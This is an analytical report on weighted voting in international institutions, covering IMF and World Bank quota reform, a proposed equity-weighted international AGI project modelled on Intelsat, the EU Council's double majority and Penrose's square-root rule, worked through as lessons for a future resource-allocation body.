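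The 45 under-represented countries own 47.5% of the shares. Issuing new shares to them would require 75% of the votes, so even if they all agreed, they would need more than half of the votes held by countries that the formula counts as over-represented. Most over-represented countries are small, and the Bank has promised to protect the voting share of the smallest poor countries, meaning every low-income country and lower-middle-income countries that own less than 0.4% of the shares. Any correction would therefore reduce the voting share of the richer or larger over-represented members, who together have enough votes to block it.

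World Bank staff ran 17 simulations in search of a compromise. Ten modelled issuing between 30,000 and 250,000 new shares, and six modelled reassigning existing shares that might go unclaimed. Some simulations protected only the smallest poor countries, while others protected developing countries more widely. None had enough support, as had also happened at the previous review in 2020. Some shareholders opposed any adjustment.

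The remaining simulation raised basic votes from 5.55% to 8% of the total. Most members own less than 1/189 of the shares and would have gained voting power. A country with 16% of the votes would have dropped to about 15.6% and could still have blocked any amendment. The combined share of the 25 low-income countries would have risen from 2% to about 2.3%. But basic votes are part of the Bank's founding treaty, so the change needed 85% of the votes, and its supporters fell short.

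The same threshold blocked other ideas. The directors discussed requiring a double majority, of countries and of votes, to choose the Bank's president, a rule other development banks already have. The remaining package of measures reduced no country's votes. It included more training for board officials, five additional secondments for officials from borrowing countries, and a working group on low-income countries.

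The Development Committee (2025) reported that Bank staff had meanwhile recalculated the benchmark twice, in February and July 2025, so the problem was clearly not a lack of good data. In October 2025 the British minister Baroness Chapman told the other governors that the right answers on shareholding "may well take us beyond this Review". The next review is due in 2030. Chapman (2025), in *World Bank Group and International Monetary Fund 2025 Development Committee Plenary*, asked for ways to look past "immediate geopolitics".

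Even IMF reforms that leave the weights in the quota formula unchanged can stall. Members agreed in 2010 to move some quota shares to emerging economies, but the US Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015. According to the IMF, it took effect on January 26, 2016.

In October 2023 the US Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, promoted a plan for the next increase that would raise every quota by the same percentage and so leave all voting shares unchanged. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2023* (2023), the United States made any later realignment conditional on China respecting the IMF's "roles and norms". The members agreed that December to increase all quotas by 50%. Colodenco and colleagues could find no recent precedent for an increase without any redistribution.

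By April 2026 the United States had still not ratified this quota increase, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just reaffirmed his support for it, Lawder reported for Reuters. In May the IMF considered giving members more time to consent to the increase, in *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

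The Fund also scaled back its plans for the promised realignment. The 2023 agreement had asked its executive board for possible approaches to realignment, perhaps including a new formula, by June 2025. In April 2025 the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the ministers who steer the Fund, put this off for a year and asked for a set of principles instead. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025) called this a downgrade.

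The resulting document, the Diriyah Guiding Principles (IMF 2026), contains eight short principles, none of which sets a numerical target for quotas or votes. Under these principles, adjustments should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, protect the quota shares of the poorest, and avoid "excessive change—whether increases or decreases" in any member's share in a single review. The last condition would rule out an immediate move to the 2008 formula's results, which would more than double China's votes. According to the preamble, members disagree about whether that formula still meets its own criteria but have agreed to work on a new one.

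The IMFC endorsed the principles in April 2026 as "a significant collective achievement". Its chair's statement, as summarized by the IMF (2026), also asked for the outstanding approvals of the 50% increase "with no further delay". *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*, a Straits Times report on the committee's October meeting in Bangkok, mentions no decision on quotas. It does say that the United States pressed the other members to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and that the final statement used neither term, a small example of the limits of voting weight when a text needs everyone's agreement.

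American and other Western officials justify holding back by arguing that there is no consensus on a realignment and that China lacks transparency, The Business Times reports. Major contributors can also argue that they need some control over money they have put at risk. Whether contributing more should earn more votes is a question of fairness. But the record of both institutions leaves little doubt that a member with enough votes to block a change can keep those votes for as long as it likes, because members vote on new weights using the old ones.

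The starting date would be extremely important for an allocation body whose voting weights did not adjust automatically. If its founders set votes by economic size just before AI transformed the world economy, the weights could be badly out of date within a few years. Weights that followed GDP automatically would instead shift votes to whichever countries grew fastest, even if most of the growth came from digital labour.

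### Votes by equity in an AGI project

Under MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, which Forethought published in January 2026, governments would buy shares and vote in proportion to them, as in a company. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would together hold 15%. Another 23% would be sold in stages to other governments, companies and individuals. The last 10% would be reserved for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked members or trained powerful AI models without the project's permission. Half of this reserve would be divided equally among countries and half by population.

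If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, each would get 0.026% from the half divided equally. India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would get another 0.89% from the half divided by population, for a total of about 0.92%. The American stake would be 57 times as large, though India has more than four times as many people as the United States.

It isn't clear that India could vote with this equity. The project's board would consist of countries with more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to buy more to get a seat. The draft treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, while countries that are only in good standing receive a fraction of the profits and access to some of the models.

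It is also unclear how to count equity held by companies, which could own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting equity, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to reach the two-thirds threshold for major decisions on its own. The only remaining check would be the second requirement, that two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agree. The smaller founders would then get their influence from being counted as countries, and their shares would hardly matter.

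MacAskill argues for giving the United States a majority on grounds of feasibility. He thinks that the most likely alternative to an international project is American domination of AI, whether by the government or by private companies, so other countries should compare 15% with nothing. The United States would also gain, because allies could share the costs, contribute talented researchers and secure the supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to stop selling it the machines that print advanced chips, or to supply China instead. Because the plan asks little of the United States, MacAskill thinks these threats might not have to be very credible.

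The argument depends heavily on how well the United States could manage alone. Eight founders that controlled essential parts of the chip supply chain could perhaps demand more than 15%, and MacAskill advises the other democracies to form a coalition before negotiating, to increase their bargaining power. He also expects political feeling to shift sharply if governments come to believe that AGI is near. So 52% is a guess about the outcome of a negotiation, and he says many of the specifics are probably wrong.

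The nine founders have about 9% of the world's population and would own 67% of the equity. China would not be a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse, but the project would encourage China to join later. He calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI.

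The plan is for developing AI, but it also touches on the allocation body's task. The draft treaty promises countries in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". It doesn't define a fair share or include the size of that share in its list of major decisions, so presumably a simple majority would settle it, and the United States would have one.

### The Intelsat precedent

MacAskill modelled the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar recount its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which a network imposed on other countries would not have provided. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with Canada,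 Japan, Australia and a group of European countries.

Members received votes according to their use of the system, which they first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States made more international calls than any other member, and counting its long-distance calls to places like Hawaii and Guam raised its share further. It began with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on the total votes new members could hold guaranteed that it would never have less than 50.5%.

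Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European government had to agree. To stop the Europeans from obstructing the project forever, the negotiators provided that the extra requirement would fall to 8.5% on some of these matters, including budgets and launches, if the members had not agreed within 60 days. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

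The arrangement met its own standards. Intelsat's satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and the Soviet rival that followed remained small.

Intelsat differs from the IMF mainly in that the American share later fell. The interim agreements obliged the United States to convene talks on a permanent replacement, which it had conceded in return for quick and favorable terms. When those talks began in 1969, delegates needed a two-thirds majority to amend any passage still in dispute, so the United States could not protect itself with its 1964 voting weight. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped American votes at 40%, however much the country used the system. They also added an assembly in which each country had one vote.

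MacAskill's draft treaty copies this feature. Its terms would be interim, and the members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An allocation body could do the same, and could avoid the IMF's difficulty by requiring a different majority for changing the weights than for everyday decisions.

A deadline helps only if the strongest member still needs the others when it arrives. The United States needed other governments' cooperation on satellites because the satellites were useless without ground stations on those governments' land. Forethought's comparison suggests that the United States now depends on its allies for AGI even more than it did for satellites, largely because of the chip supply chain. But that dependence might not last five years after AGI if AI systems could by then design and build the chips in the United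 States.

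## The double majority in the Council of the European Union

The Council of the European Union, made up of one minister from each of the 27 member states, updates its voting weights every January. Its rules require it to use the latest population figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, so governments don't have to bargain over each revision as they do at the IMF.

The Council shares the power to make EU law with the European Parliament. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, an official guide, it adopts about 80% of EU legislation by "qualified majority", the EU's name for its double majority. A proposal from the European Commission passes if it meets two conditions:

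- At least 55% of the member states vote for it, which currently means 15 of 27.
- The states that vote for it have at least 65% of the Union's population.

It takes at least four states to block a proposal. If only three oppose it, it passes even when the other 24 have less than 65% of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against. When the treaties require unanimity, however, an abstention doesn't stop a proposal from passing.

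Article 238, in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), sets a higher threshold for proposals that come from neither the Commission nor the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy. These need 72% of the states, or 20 of 27, and the same 65% of the population. The Commission must promote the interests of the Union as a whole, so its drafts should be less likely to favor one group of states. An allocation body with no independent office to draft its proposals would have more reason to adopt the 72% threshold than the 55% one.

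### One vote worked through

Suppose the Commission proposes a law in 2026, and Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Austria and Hungary vote against it. The other 22 states vote in favour, well above the 15 needed. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the official population figures for the year. The Union has 452,162,974 people, so the states in favour must represent at least 293,905,933. They represent 294,274,492, so the law passes by a margin of 368,559 people.

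If Malta, which has 574,250 people, abstained, the total would drop to 293,700,242 and the law would fail. Malta is the smallest member, so any of the 22 supporters could defeat this law by abstaining.

The table shows this vote and four others, using the same population figures.

| States opposed or abstaining | States in favor | Population in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Poland, Netherlands, Austria, Hungary | 22 | 65.08% | Passes |
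| The same five and Malta | 21 | 64.95% | Fails |
| Germany, France, Italy | 24 | 53.2% | Passes, because only three oppose |
| The 13 smallest states | 14 | 90.4% | Fails |
| The 8 smallest states, on a proposal that needs 72% of states | 19 | 96.8% | Fails |

The population condition protects the inhabitants of large states. Without it, the 15 smallest members could pass laws with 14% of the population. The condition on the number of states protects small countries, because the five largest members have 66% of the population and could otherwise legislate alone. The four-state rule keeps the largest members from blocking too easily. Germany and France together have 33.6% of the population, so without the rule they could exceed the 35% blocking threshold with a third state only slightly larger than Denmark.

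Thirteen small states with 9.6% of the Union's population can block a law. That is about ten times the share of world population that the 65 smallest members of the United Nations need to block a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. The EU has the advantage that its members are closer in size. Germany has 145 times as many people as Malta, a small ratio compared with that between the largest and smallest UN members.

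### Why it replaced negotiated weights

Until 2014 each government had a fixed number of votes. The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, set the last version of these weights before the EU expanded into central and eastern Europe. Germany, France, Britain and Italy got 29 votes each, Spain and Poland 27, and so on down to 3 for Malta. A proposal needed 255 of the 345 votes and the support of a majority of states. If any government asked for a check, those states also had to represent at least 62% of the EU's population.

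These numbers did not come from a formula. Germany had more than twice as many people as Poland but only two more votes. Kirsch and Langner (2010), in *Invariably suboptimal*, described the weights as the result of negotiation "rather than of a plausible algorithm", and pointed out that governments had to negotiate again whenever a country joined.

The Nice rules also made it very hard to pass anything. According to Kirsch and Langner, only 2.03% of all possible coalitions could win, so if every government voted by coin toss, about one proposal in fifty would succeed. The share was 22% in the six-member Community of 1958. The double majority raised it from 2.03% to 12.83% for the 27 members at the time, which included Britain but not Croatia.

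EU governments first wrote the double majority into a draft constitution, which French and Dutch voters rejected in referendums. The Treaty of Lisbon, signed in 2007, kept the rule. Poland had proposed weights based on the square root of population, a plan known as the Jagiellonian Compromise, but the other governments turned it down. The double majority took effect on November 1, 2014, although any member state could ask for a vote under the Nice rules until March 31, 2017.

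*Proposal for reforming voting rules in the Council of the European Union*, by the Hungarian research institute Századvég, lists four things that governments want from a voting rule. It should respect population, leave every state some influence, allow the Council to reach decisions, and adapt automatically when members join or leave. The double majority clearly does better than the Nice rules on the last two, but Századvég contends that it also shifted a large amount of power away from central Europe.

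### Who gains and who loses

Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018), in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*, calculated voting power for the 27 current members, using populations from a few years before Britain left. The table compares each state's share of total voting power with its share under a square-root system, which would give every citizen equal influence if people voted independently. Two of the researchers, Słomczyński and Życzkowski, designed that system, so they weren't neutral about the benchmark, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

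| Member | Population (millions) | Share of power, double majority | Share of power, equal influence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 81.1 | 11.89% | 9.89% | +20% |
| France | 66.4 | 9.96% | 8.97% | +11% |
| Spain | 46.4 | 7.65% | 7.52% | +2% |
| Poland | 38.0 | 6.54% | 6.80% | −4% |
| Romania | 19.9 | 4.00% | 4.91% | −19% |
| Netherlands | 17.2 | 3.70% | 4.56% | −19% |
| Sweden | 9.8 | 2.84% | 3.44% | −17% |
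| Ireland | 4.6 | 2.22% | 2.37% | −6% |
| Lithuania | 2.9 | 2.02% | 1.88% | +7% |
| Estonia | 1.3 | 1.82% | 1.26% | +44% |
| Malta | 0.4 | 1.71% | 0.72% | +138% |

The four largest states and the seven smallest have more power than the benchmark would give them. The 16 in between, from Poland down to Croatia, have less, and they contain 40% of the population.

The reason is mostly geometric. The power shares lie close to a straight line, with each state getting about 1.7% for membership plus roughly an eighth of a percentage point for every million inhabitants. The square root of population rises steeply for small countries and then flattens out, so a straight line can cross it at most twice. Here the crossings are at about 3 or 4 million people and about 40 million. The line is below the curve between these points and above it elsewhere.

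The membership condition accounts for nearly all of Malta's power. Under the population condition alone, Malta would have 0.09% of the power and Germany 18.2%.

The Nice rules also had distortions, but smaller ones by this standard. For the 27 members of 2008, Kirsch and Langner put Germany's fair share at 9.4%. Nice gave it 7.8%, and the double majority gave it 11.5%. Poland's fair share was 6.4%, and its actual share fell from 7.4% under Nice to 5.6% under the double majority, so part of what it lost was an advantage it had bargained for. Kirsch and Langner then tried hundreds of other thresholds for the double majority to remove the distortion. The best was 17 states and 77.5% of the population, which still gave Malta more than twice its fair share and let only 2.2% of coalitions win.

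Petróczy and Csató (2023) do not accept the benchmark in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*. They think EU governments tend to have similar preferences, which makes coin tosses a poor model. They instead use the Shapley–Shubik index, which supposes that governments join a coalition one at a time in random order. Each government's score is the share of orders in which its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. They also compare the result with each state's population instead of its square root, because they think citizens of one country tend to have similar views.

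By this measure, the seven most populous members all have too little power, and the other 20, with a quarter of the population, have too much. Germany has 17.9% of the power and 18.6% of the people. The Netherlands and Romania, the worst-off members in the table above, fall only about 10% short of their share. Poland does badly again, with 6.8% of the power and 8.4% of the people. Both studies find that the smallest states have more than their share, but they differ on Germany because they make different assumptions about how far people in one country think alike.

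### Brexit and population change

Before Britain left in 2020, Kirsch and colleagues calculated that its departure would increase the share of power held by most remaining states, but not by the eight smallest, even though there would be fewer members to share it. Poland's share would rise by 29%, Spain's by 24% and Germany's by 17%, while Malta's would fall by 4%.

The main cause was rounding. With 28 states, 55% was 15.4, so a proposal needed 16 states. With 27, 55% is 14.85, so a proposal needs 15. Small states get most of their power from the count of states, and the lower threshold made their votes less necessary. If the threshold had stayed at 16, Malta's share of power would have risen by 24% and Germany's would have fallen by 3%.

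Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy (2018), in *Brexit*, found that when another country leaves the EU, the large states gain voting power if the departure changes the number of states required for a majority. The next departure would not change that number, because 55% of 26 is 14.3, which still rounds up to 15.

Population changes shift power much more gradually. Between the 2023 and 2026 figures, Spain's share of the Union's population rose from 10.60% to 10.86%, while Poland's fell from 8.41% to 8.29%. But small changes can accumulate over decades. The combined share of power of Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia had already dropped from 17% to 13% under the Lisbon rule, and Századvég expects it to fall by about two more percentage points.

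### Changing the rule before the next enlargement

Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, calculated how voting power would change if the EU admitted Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. The six would add 3.9% to the EU's population but raise the number of states that a proposal needs from 15 to 19. Together they would have 12% of the power. The smallest current members would also gain power, despite sharing it with more states, and the largest would lose some.

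If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia also joined, every current member's share would shrink. Germany's would fall from 12.2% to 10.1%. Ukraine would have 5.4%, more than Poland, but the calculation assumes that Ukraine has nearly 41 million people, and the war has made that figure very uncertain.

In September 2023 a Franco-German working group proposed changing both thresholds to 60%. Petróczy and Csató tested the proposal on the present 27 members and found that it strongly favors small states, although it looks like an even trade between large and small. The number of states required would rise from 15 to 17, and the share of coalitions that can win would fall from 13.2% to 8.4%. According to Petróczy and Csató, the working group had not examined these effects. Because of rounding, the change from 55% to 60% would raise the requirement by only one state in a Union of 33, from 19 to 20.

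Petróczy and Csató suggest lowering both thresholds together, so that the effects on large and small states roughly cancel out. With thresholds of 14 states and 61% of the population, 20.8% of coalitions could win, and no country would lose more than 2% of its present power. With 13 states and 57% of the population, 30.1% could win, and the largest loss would be 3.2%. The second option would be harder to defend in public, since 13 of 27 states isn't a majority.

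They also found that every rule that makes decisions easier leaves either most of the states or most of the people with less power. Changing the thresholds means amending the treaties, which every member state must ratify, so even a very small state that stood to lose power could veto the reform. The EU's weights adjust to population automatically, but its thresholds are as hard to change as the IMF's quotas.

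Századvég, a Hungarian institute, proposes bringing back a single voting weight for each country, calculated from the square root of its population. The weights would still adjust automatically when populations or membership changed. It suggests judging fairness by the Nice weights, because they were the last that all members had jointly agreed on. That argument is weak, since every member also ratified the Treaty of Lisbon. The institute is also not a disinterested party, because Hungary was one of the countries that lost most from the change.

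### Whether the formula matters when governments agree

A defender of the double majority can reply that these calculations have little to do with how the Council works. Ministers rarely put a proposal to a formal vote, preferring to negotiate until nobody objects strongly. If nearly everyone agrees in the end, it hardly matters whether Romania has 4% or 5% of the voting power.

But negotiators know what would happen if they did vote. *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), describes how governments keep track of which coalitions could adopt or block a proposal, and how reaching a qualified majority puts pressure on the rest to agree. In the example vote above, the five opponents are just short of a blocking minority, so the other 22 could tell them that the law will pass with or without their support.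 If Malta had doubts too, the six could block it unless it was changed. The final record might show a consensus in both cases, even though the content of the law would differ.

Governments made a rule about the threat, which is one sign that it works. The Council of the European Union's *New method of calculating a qualified majority* describes a procedure called Ioannina-bis, which lets a minority that comes close to blocking a proposal ask the Council to keep looking for a solution within a reasonable time. The minority can delay the proposal this way but can't veto it.

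Voting power also appears to affect how the EU divides its budget among members. Petróczy and Csató cite a 2004 analysis by Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén in which it accounted for as much as 90% of the variation in members' shares. Later research suggests that the effect may be smaller but is still significant. These findings come from a period when the EU had different voting rules, and it is hard to separate the effect of a state's votes from the effects of its size, its poverty or the number of its farmers. Even so, they are a warning for a body whose only job would be to allocate resources.

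The defence therefore shows that formal votes are rare, but not that weights are unimportant. It also depends on conditions an allocation body might lack. EU ministers meet often on many subjects, so a government that gives way on fishing can expect a favor on transport. An allocation body that settled the human–digital split permanently would have few later favors to offer the losers.

The EU doesn't use the double majority for everything. The Council of the European Union's *Voting system* explains that matters the member states consider sensitive, including taxation and most foreign policy, still require unanimity. A permanent division of the world's resources would be more sensitive than either. European governments have spent decades building trust in one another and still insist on a veto over their taxes, so they would probably want a veto over that division too.

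## Penrose's square-root rule: derivation and threshold

Penrose devised the square-root rule for the UN General Assembly, long before anyone applied it to Europe. The mathematician Moshé Machover (2007) writes in *Penrose's square-root rule and the EU Council of Ministers* that in 1946 Penrose, like many people, hoped the UN would grow into a federal world government. The Cold War soon ended that hope, and scholars of voting forgot the rule along with the rest of Penrose's theory.

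Others later reinvented the idea. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace several of these reinventions and blame them for lasting confusion about what voting power measures. Banzhaf applied his version to American county governments in 1966 and to the Electoral College, which formally chooses the US president, in 1968. Researchers began to apply the rule to the EU's Council only in the late 1990s, almost forty years after the Council began work.

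### One vote among millions

A citizen's vote changes a national result only when everyone else splits evenly. In a country of three voters, the other two can vote in four ways, and two of those are ties, so the third voter decides half the time. With five voters, the other four can vote in 16 ways and tie in six of them, or 37.5%. These figures hold if citizens vote like independent tosses of a fair coin, which is how the Penrose–Banzhaf measure treats states.

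The same reasoning works for any number of voters N. Call the number of other voters 2j, so that a tie means j votes on each side. The others can vote in 2^(2j) ways, and (2j)! / (j! × j!) of these are ties, where j! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to j. The chance of a tie is therefore

P = (2j)! / (j! × j! × 2^(2j))

For a country of millions these products are enormous, but Stirling's approximation replaces n! with √(2πn) × (n/e)^n, where e is about 2.718. The large powers then cancel and leave 1/√(πj). Since j is almost exactly half of N, this gives

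P ≈ √(2 / (πN))

The approximation is good even for small groups. For 101 voters it gives 7.94%, and the exact figure is 7.96%. For one million voters, the chance that a given vote decides the outcome is about 0.0008, or one in 1,250. For one hundred million it is about 0.00008, or one in 12,500. A hundred times as many voters therefore makes each vote only ten times less likely to decide the outcome.

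The same pattern appears in the random walk, in which a particle jumps one step left or right at random. If each yes vote is a step to the right and each no vote a step to the left, the chance of a tie is the chance that the particle is back where it started after N steps, as Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011) point out in *Square root voting system, optimal treshold and π*. The average distance from the start, or the average margin, is √(2N/π), which is about 800 votes for one million voters and about 8,000 for one hundred million. With the larger electorate, the plausible results spread over a range ten times as wide, so an exact tie is a tenth as likely.

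### From citizens to states

A citizen's influence on the common body is the chance of swaying the vote at home multiplied by the chance that the home state then sways the body:

influence = √(2 / (πN)) × the state's voting power

If a state of one million people and a state of one hundred million had equal power in the common body, a citizen of the small state would have ten times the influence of a citizen of the large one. If power were proportional to population, the large state would have a hundred times the power, and its citizens would have ten times the influence of the small state's. Citizens of both states have equal influence when the large state has ten times the power of the small one. In general, as Życzkowski, Słomczyński and Zastawniak (2006) explain in *Physics for fairer voting*, a state's power has to grow with the square root of its population N, because a citizen's chance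 of deciding the vote at home shrinks as 1/√N.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński credit Morriss with a different argument for the same rule, based on the net number of people a delegate speaks for. In one of their examples, 30 million Italians favor a proposal, 29 million oppose it, and all 43 million Spaniards oppose it. If votes are proportional to population, Italy casts 59 million votes in favor and outvotes Spain, although people in the two countries oppose the proposal by 72 million to 30 million. Italy's margin of one million would be a better measure of how many votes its delegate should cast. Nobody knows the margin in each country on every question, but if voters decide by coin toss, the average margin among N voters is √(2N/π), which again grows with the square root of the population.

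In Morriss's version, if the threshold is 50% and populations are large, square-root weights minimize the average number of citizens who disagree with the body's decisions. The designer of an allocation body could therefore support the rule without caring about anyone's chance of casting a decisive vote, although both arguments assume that citizens vote as if by tossing coins.

### Why square-root weights are not yet square-root power

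The rule concerns power, but a treaty can only assign votes, and a state's power can be out of proportion to its votes. Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine a union of one state with 80 million people and eight states with 10 million each. If votes follow population and a proposal needs more than half of them, the large state has exactly half. It can pass anything with the help of one small state, and nothing can pass without the large state's support. Its vote is decisive in 255 of the 256 ways the others can vote, while each small state's vote is decisive in only one of 256.

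Square-root weights give the large state √8, or 2.83, times as many votes as a small state. Penrose's rule requires it to have 2.83 times the power too, but it has much more with a simple-majority threshold. The table shows the number of decisive cases at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Decisive cases, large state (of 256) | Decisive cases, each small state (of 256) | Ratio of power |
|---|---|---|---|
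| Just over 50% | 182 | 42 | 4.33 |
| 54% | 126 | 56 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 154 | 42 | 3.67 |
| 68.5% | 92 | 36 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 37 | 21 | 1.76 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The ratio jumps whenever one kind of coalition stops winning, because nine members can form few distinct coalitions. No threshold gives exactly 2.83. The closest result, 2.56, occurs at thresholds from about 65% to 72%. In general, low thresholds favor the large state and high ones favor the small states, until everyone has the same power at unanimity. Power comes close to matching weight somewhere in between.

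### The threshold that closes the gap

With more members, the jumps become small and the match becomes almost exact. Słomczyński and Życzkowski gave the 25 states that belonged to the EU in 2004 square-root weights, then calculated each state's power at different thresholds. At about 62%, every state's share of power was practically equal to its share of votes. With Romania and Bulgaria added, making 27 members, the best threshold was 61.4%, and no state's two shares differed by more than 0.01 percentage points. Germany, for example, had 9.55% of the votes and 9.54% of the power.

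The result also held for populations other than Europe's. For each of a hundred random sets of populations at each size of union, power and weight approximately agreed at some threshold. The best threshold fell as membership grew, from an average of 66% for ten states to 61.4% for 26.

A state is decisive when the other states' yes votes fall short of the threshold by no more than its own weight. If every state tosses a coin, the total of yes votes follows a bell curve centred on half of all votes. Leaving out Malta hardly changes the curve, but leaving out Germany narrows it, so totals near the middle become more likely and totals far from it less likely. Germany therefore has more power than its share of the weight if the threshold is near the middle, and less if it is far above. The best threshold is one standard deviation (a measure of the curve's spread) above the middle, where the effect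 changes sign and Germany's power matches its weight.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński turned this into a formula:

best threshold ≈ ½ × (1 + √(total population) / (sum of the square roots of the states' populations))

For the imaginary nine-state union, the formula gives a threshold of 68.5%, within the range that produced the closest match. In a large body where every member voted by coin toss, about 15.9% of proposals would pass, however many members joined, because that is the share of a bell curve lying more than one standard deviation above the mean. The share is about 13% under the EU's double majority and only 2% under the Nice rules.

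The formula requires everyone's population, so the best threshold would shift slightly with every census. To avoid this, Życzkowski and Słomczyński averaged it over all possible distributions of population among M states and got a shortcut that depends only on M:

threshold ≈ 1/2 + 1/√(πM)

This gives about 61% for 27 states and 54% for 193. Countries' populations are more unequal than the average random set, so the full formula gives a slightly higher threshold of about 55.6% for 193 countries, using 2005 figures.

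The 61.6% often quoted as the best threshold for the EU comes from Machover, who got 61.57% using the full formula and the 2006 populations. For 27 members, Słomczyński and Życzkowski got 61.4% and, in their later paper, 61.5%. These differences have no practical effect on any member's voting power.

Rounding can matter more when there are few members. Kurth (2007), in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, gives an example with four countries that have 45.05%, 25.03%, 20.03% and 9.89% of the votes. The three smaller countries together have 54.95%, slightly more than the 54.94% held by the largest and smallest together. The best threshold lies between these two totals. If a treaty rounds the weights to one decimal place, the order of the totals reverses, the best threshold moves to between 65.1% and 70.1%, and the mismatch between power and weight doubles. In a second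 example, rounding improves the match between power and weight. A treaty that used this method would therefore have to state how many decimal places count and base the threshold on the rounded weights.

### The Jagiellonian Compromise

In 2004 the mathematician Słomczyński and the physicist Życzkowski, both at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, proposed this system for the EU's Council. Each government would have votes in proportion to the square root of its country's population, and a proposal would pass if it reached the best threshold, with no count of states and no separate population test. The press named the plan the Jagiellonian Compromise. It would have given the largest states more power than they had under the Nice rules but less than under the double majority.

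Sweden had already proposed something similar in the negotiations that led to the Treaty of Nice, but the other governments showed little interest. The proposed weights roughly followed the square root of population, but the 71.57% threshold was too high for voting power to match them. VoxEU's *Poland's square-root-ness* describes the proposal as a push for Penrose's rule. Machover, who had analyzed it with Felsenthal in 2000, thinks Sweden only wanted a convenient way to give large states more votes but fewer per head, as the EU had always done.

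Poland made the next attempt, this time asking for the Compromise itself, when EU leaders met in Brussels in June 2007 to agree on what became the Treaty of Lisbon. According to Machover, Poland argued very insistently for the square root but ended up virtually isolated.

Poland should have had many allies. Słomczyński and Życzkowski found that 16 of the 27 members, from Spain down to Ireland, would have had more power under the Compromise than under the double majority. Felsenthal and Machover calculated that countries of about 11 million people, such as Greece, Portugal and Belgium, had the most to gain. But Belgium's share of power would have risen only from 2.8% to 3.4%, which was probably too little to justify reopening a deal that every government had signed in 2004. The largest states and the very smallest would have lost power. Poland was also asking for less than it had under the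 Nice rules.

Machover adds that few politicians or officials can follow the argument. Most people understand what it means to have more votes than someone else, but they don't understand voting power or how it differs from the number of votes. The Compromise's weights can be explained quite well without mentioning voting power, because they require only a square root, which people remember from school. The 61.6% threshold is harder to explain, because a minister asked at home why it was the right number would have had to talk about coin tosses and bell curves.

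In 2021 the Hungarian institute Századvég tried to revive square-root weights for the Council. Sweden, Poland and Hungary are mid-sized countries, which tend to lose power under the double majority. Their support for the rule makes it easier for other governments to dismiss it as special pleading, though it doesn't make the rule less fair.

Penrose warned in 1952 that requiring every decision to pass one vote by population and another by country, the kind of rule the EU later chose, "would tend to favour large countries". So far, mostly scientific associations have used the square-root rule. By 2006, according to Słomczyński and Życzkowski, they included the International Genetics Federation and the International Mycological Association. The World Federalist Movement used it too.

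### Machover's criteria for the threshold

Machover supports the square-root rule and considers the Jagiellonian threshold ideal or nearly so. But he advises fellow supporters not to insist on that threshold, because other reasonable considerations lead to different numbers.

Transparency is the best argument for a 61.6% threshold. At that threshold, a state's share of the votes is also its share of the power, so governments can read their influence directly from the list of weights. At other thresholds, the designers would have to adjust the weights to get square-root power. The economist Dennis Leech has written an algorithm that searches for suitable weights, and he and Machover used it to find them for the 27 states at every threshold from 51% to 99%. But these adjusted weights would be harder to explain.

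Two democratic criteria point towards a threshold barely above 50%. Machover wants to maximize citizens' total influence and to avoid decisions that most citizens oppose. When opponents of a decision outnumber its supporters, he calls the difference the *majority deficit*. Życzkowski and Słomczyński give an example with seven states, one of 49 million people, three of 16 million and three of 1 million. The largest state and the three smallest favor a proposal by small majorities, and three-quarters of the people in the other three oppose it. A double majority rule, with thresholds of 50% for both states and population, passes the proposal even though 39 million people support it and 61 million oppose it, a deficit of 22 million. Under square-root weights, the states in favor have 10 of the 22 votes, so the proposal fails.

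The average deficit over all possible votes rises with the threshold, quickly at first, and stays level above about 77%. Citizens' total influence falls linearly as the average deficit rises, so minimizing the average deficit always maximizes total influence.

A low threshold also increases efficiency, the chance that a proposal passes if each member votes by coin toss. With 27 members, efficiency drops rapidly as the threshold rises from 51%, and Machover considers it dangerously small from about 73%, a level that Sweden's proposal came close to.

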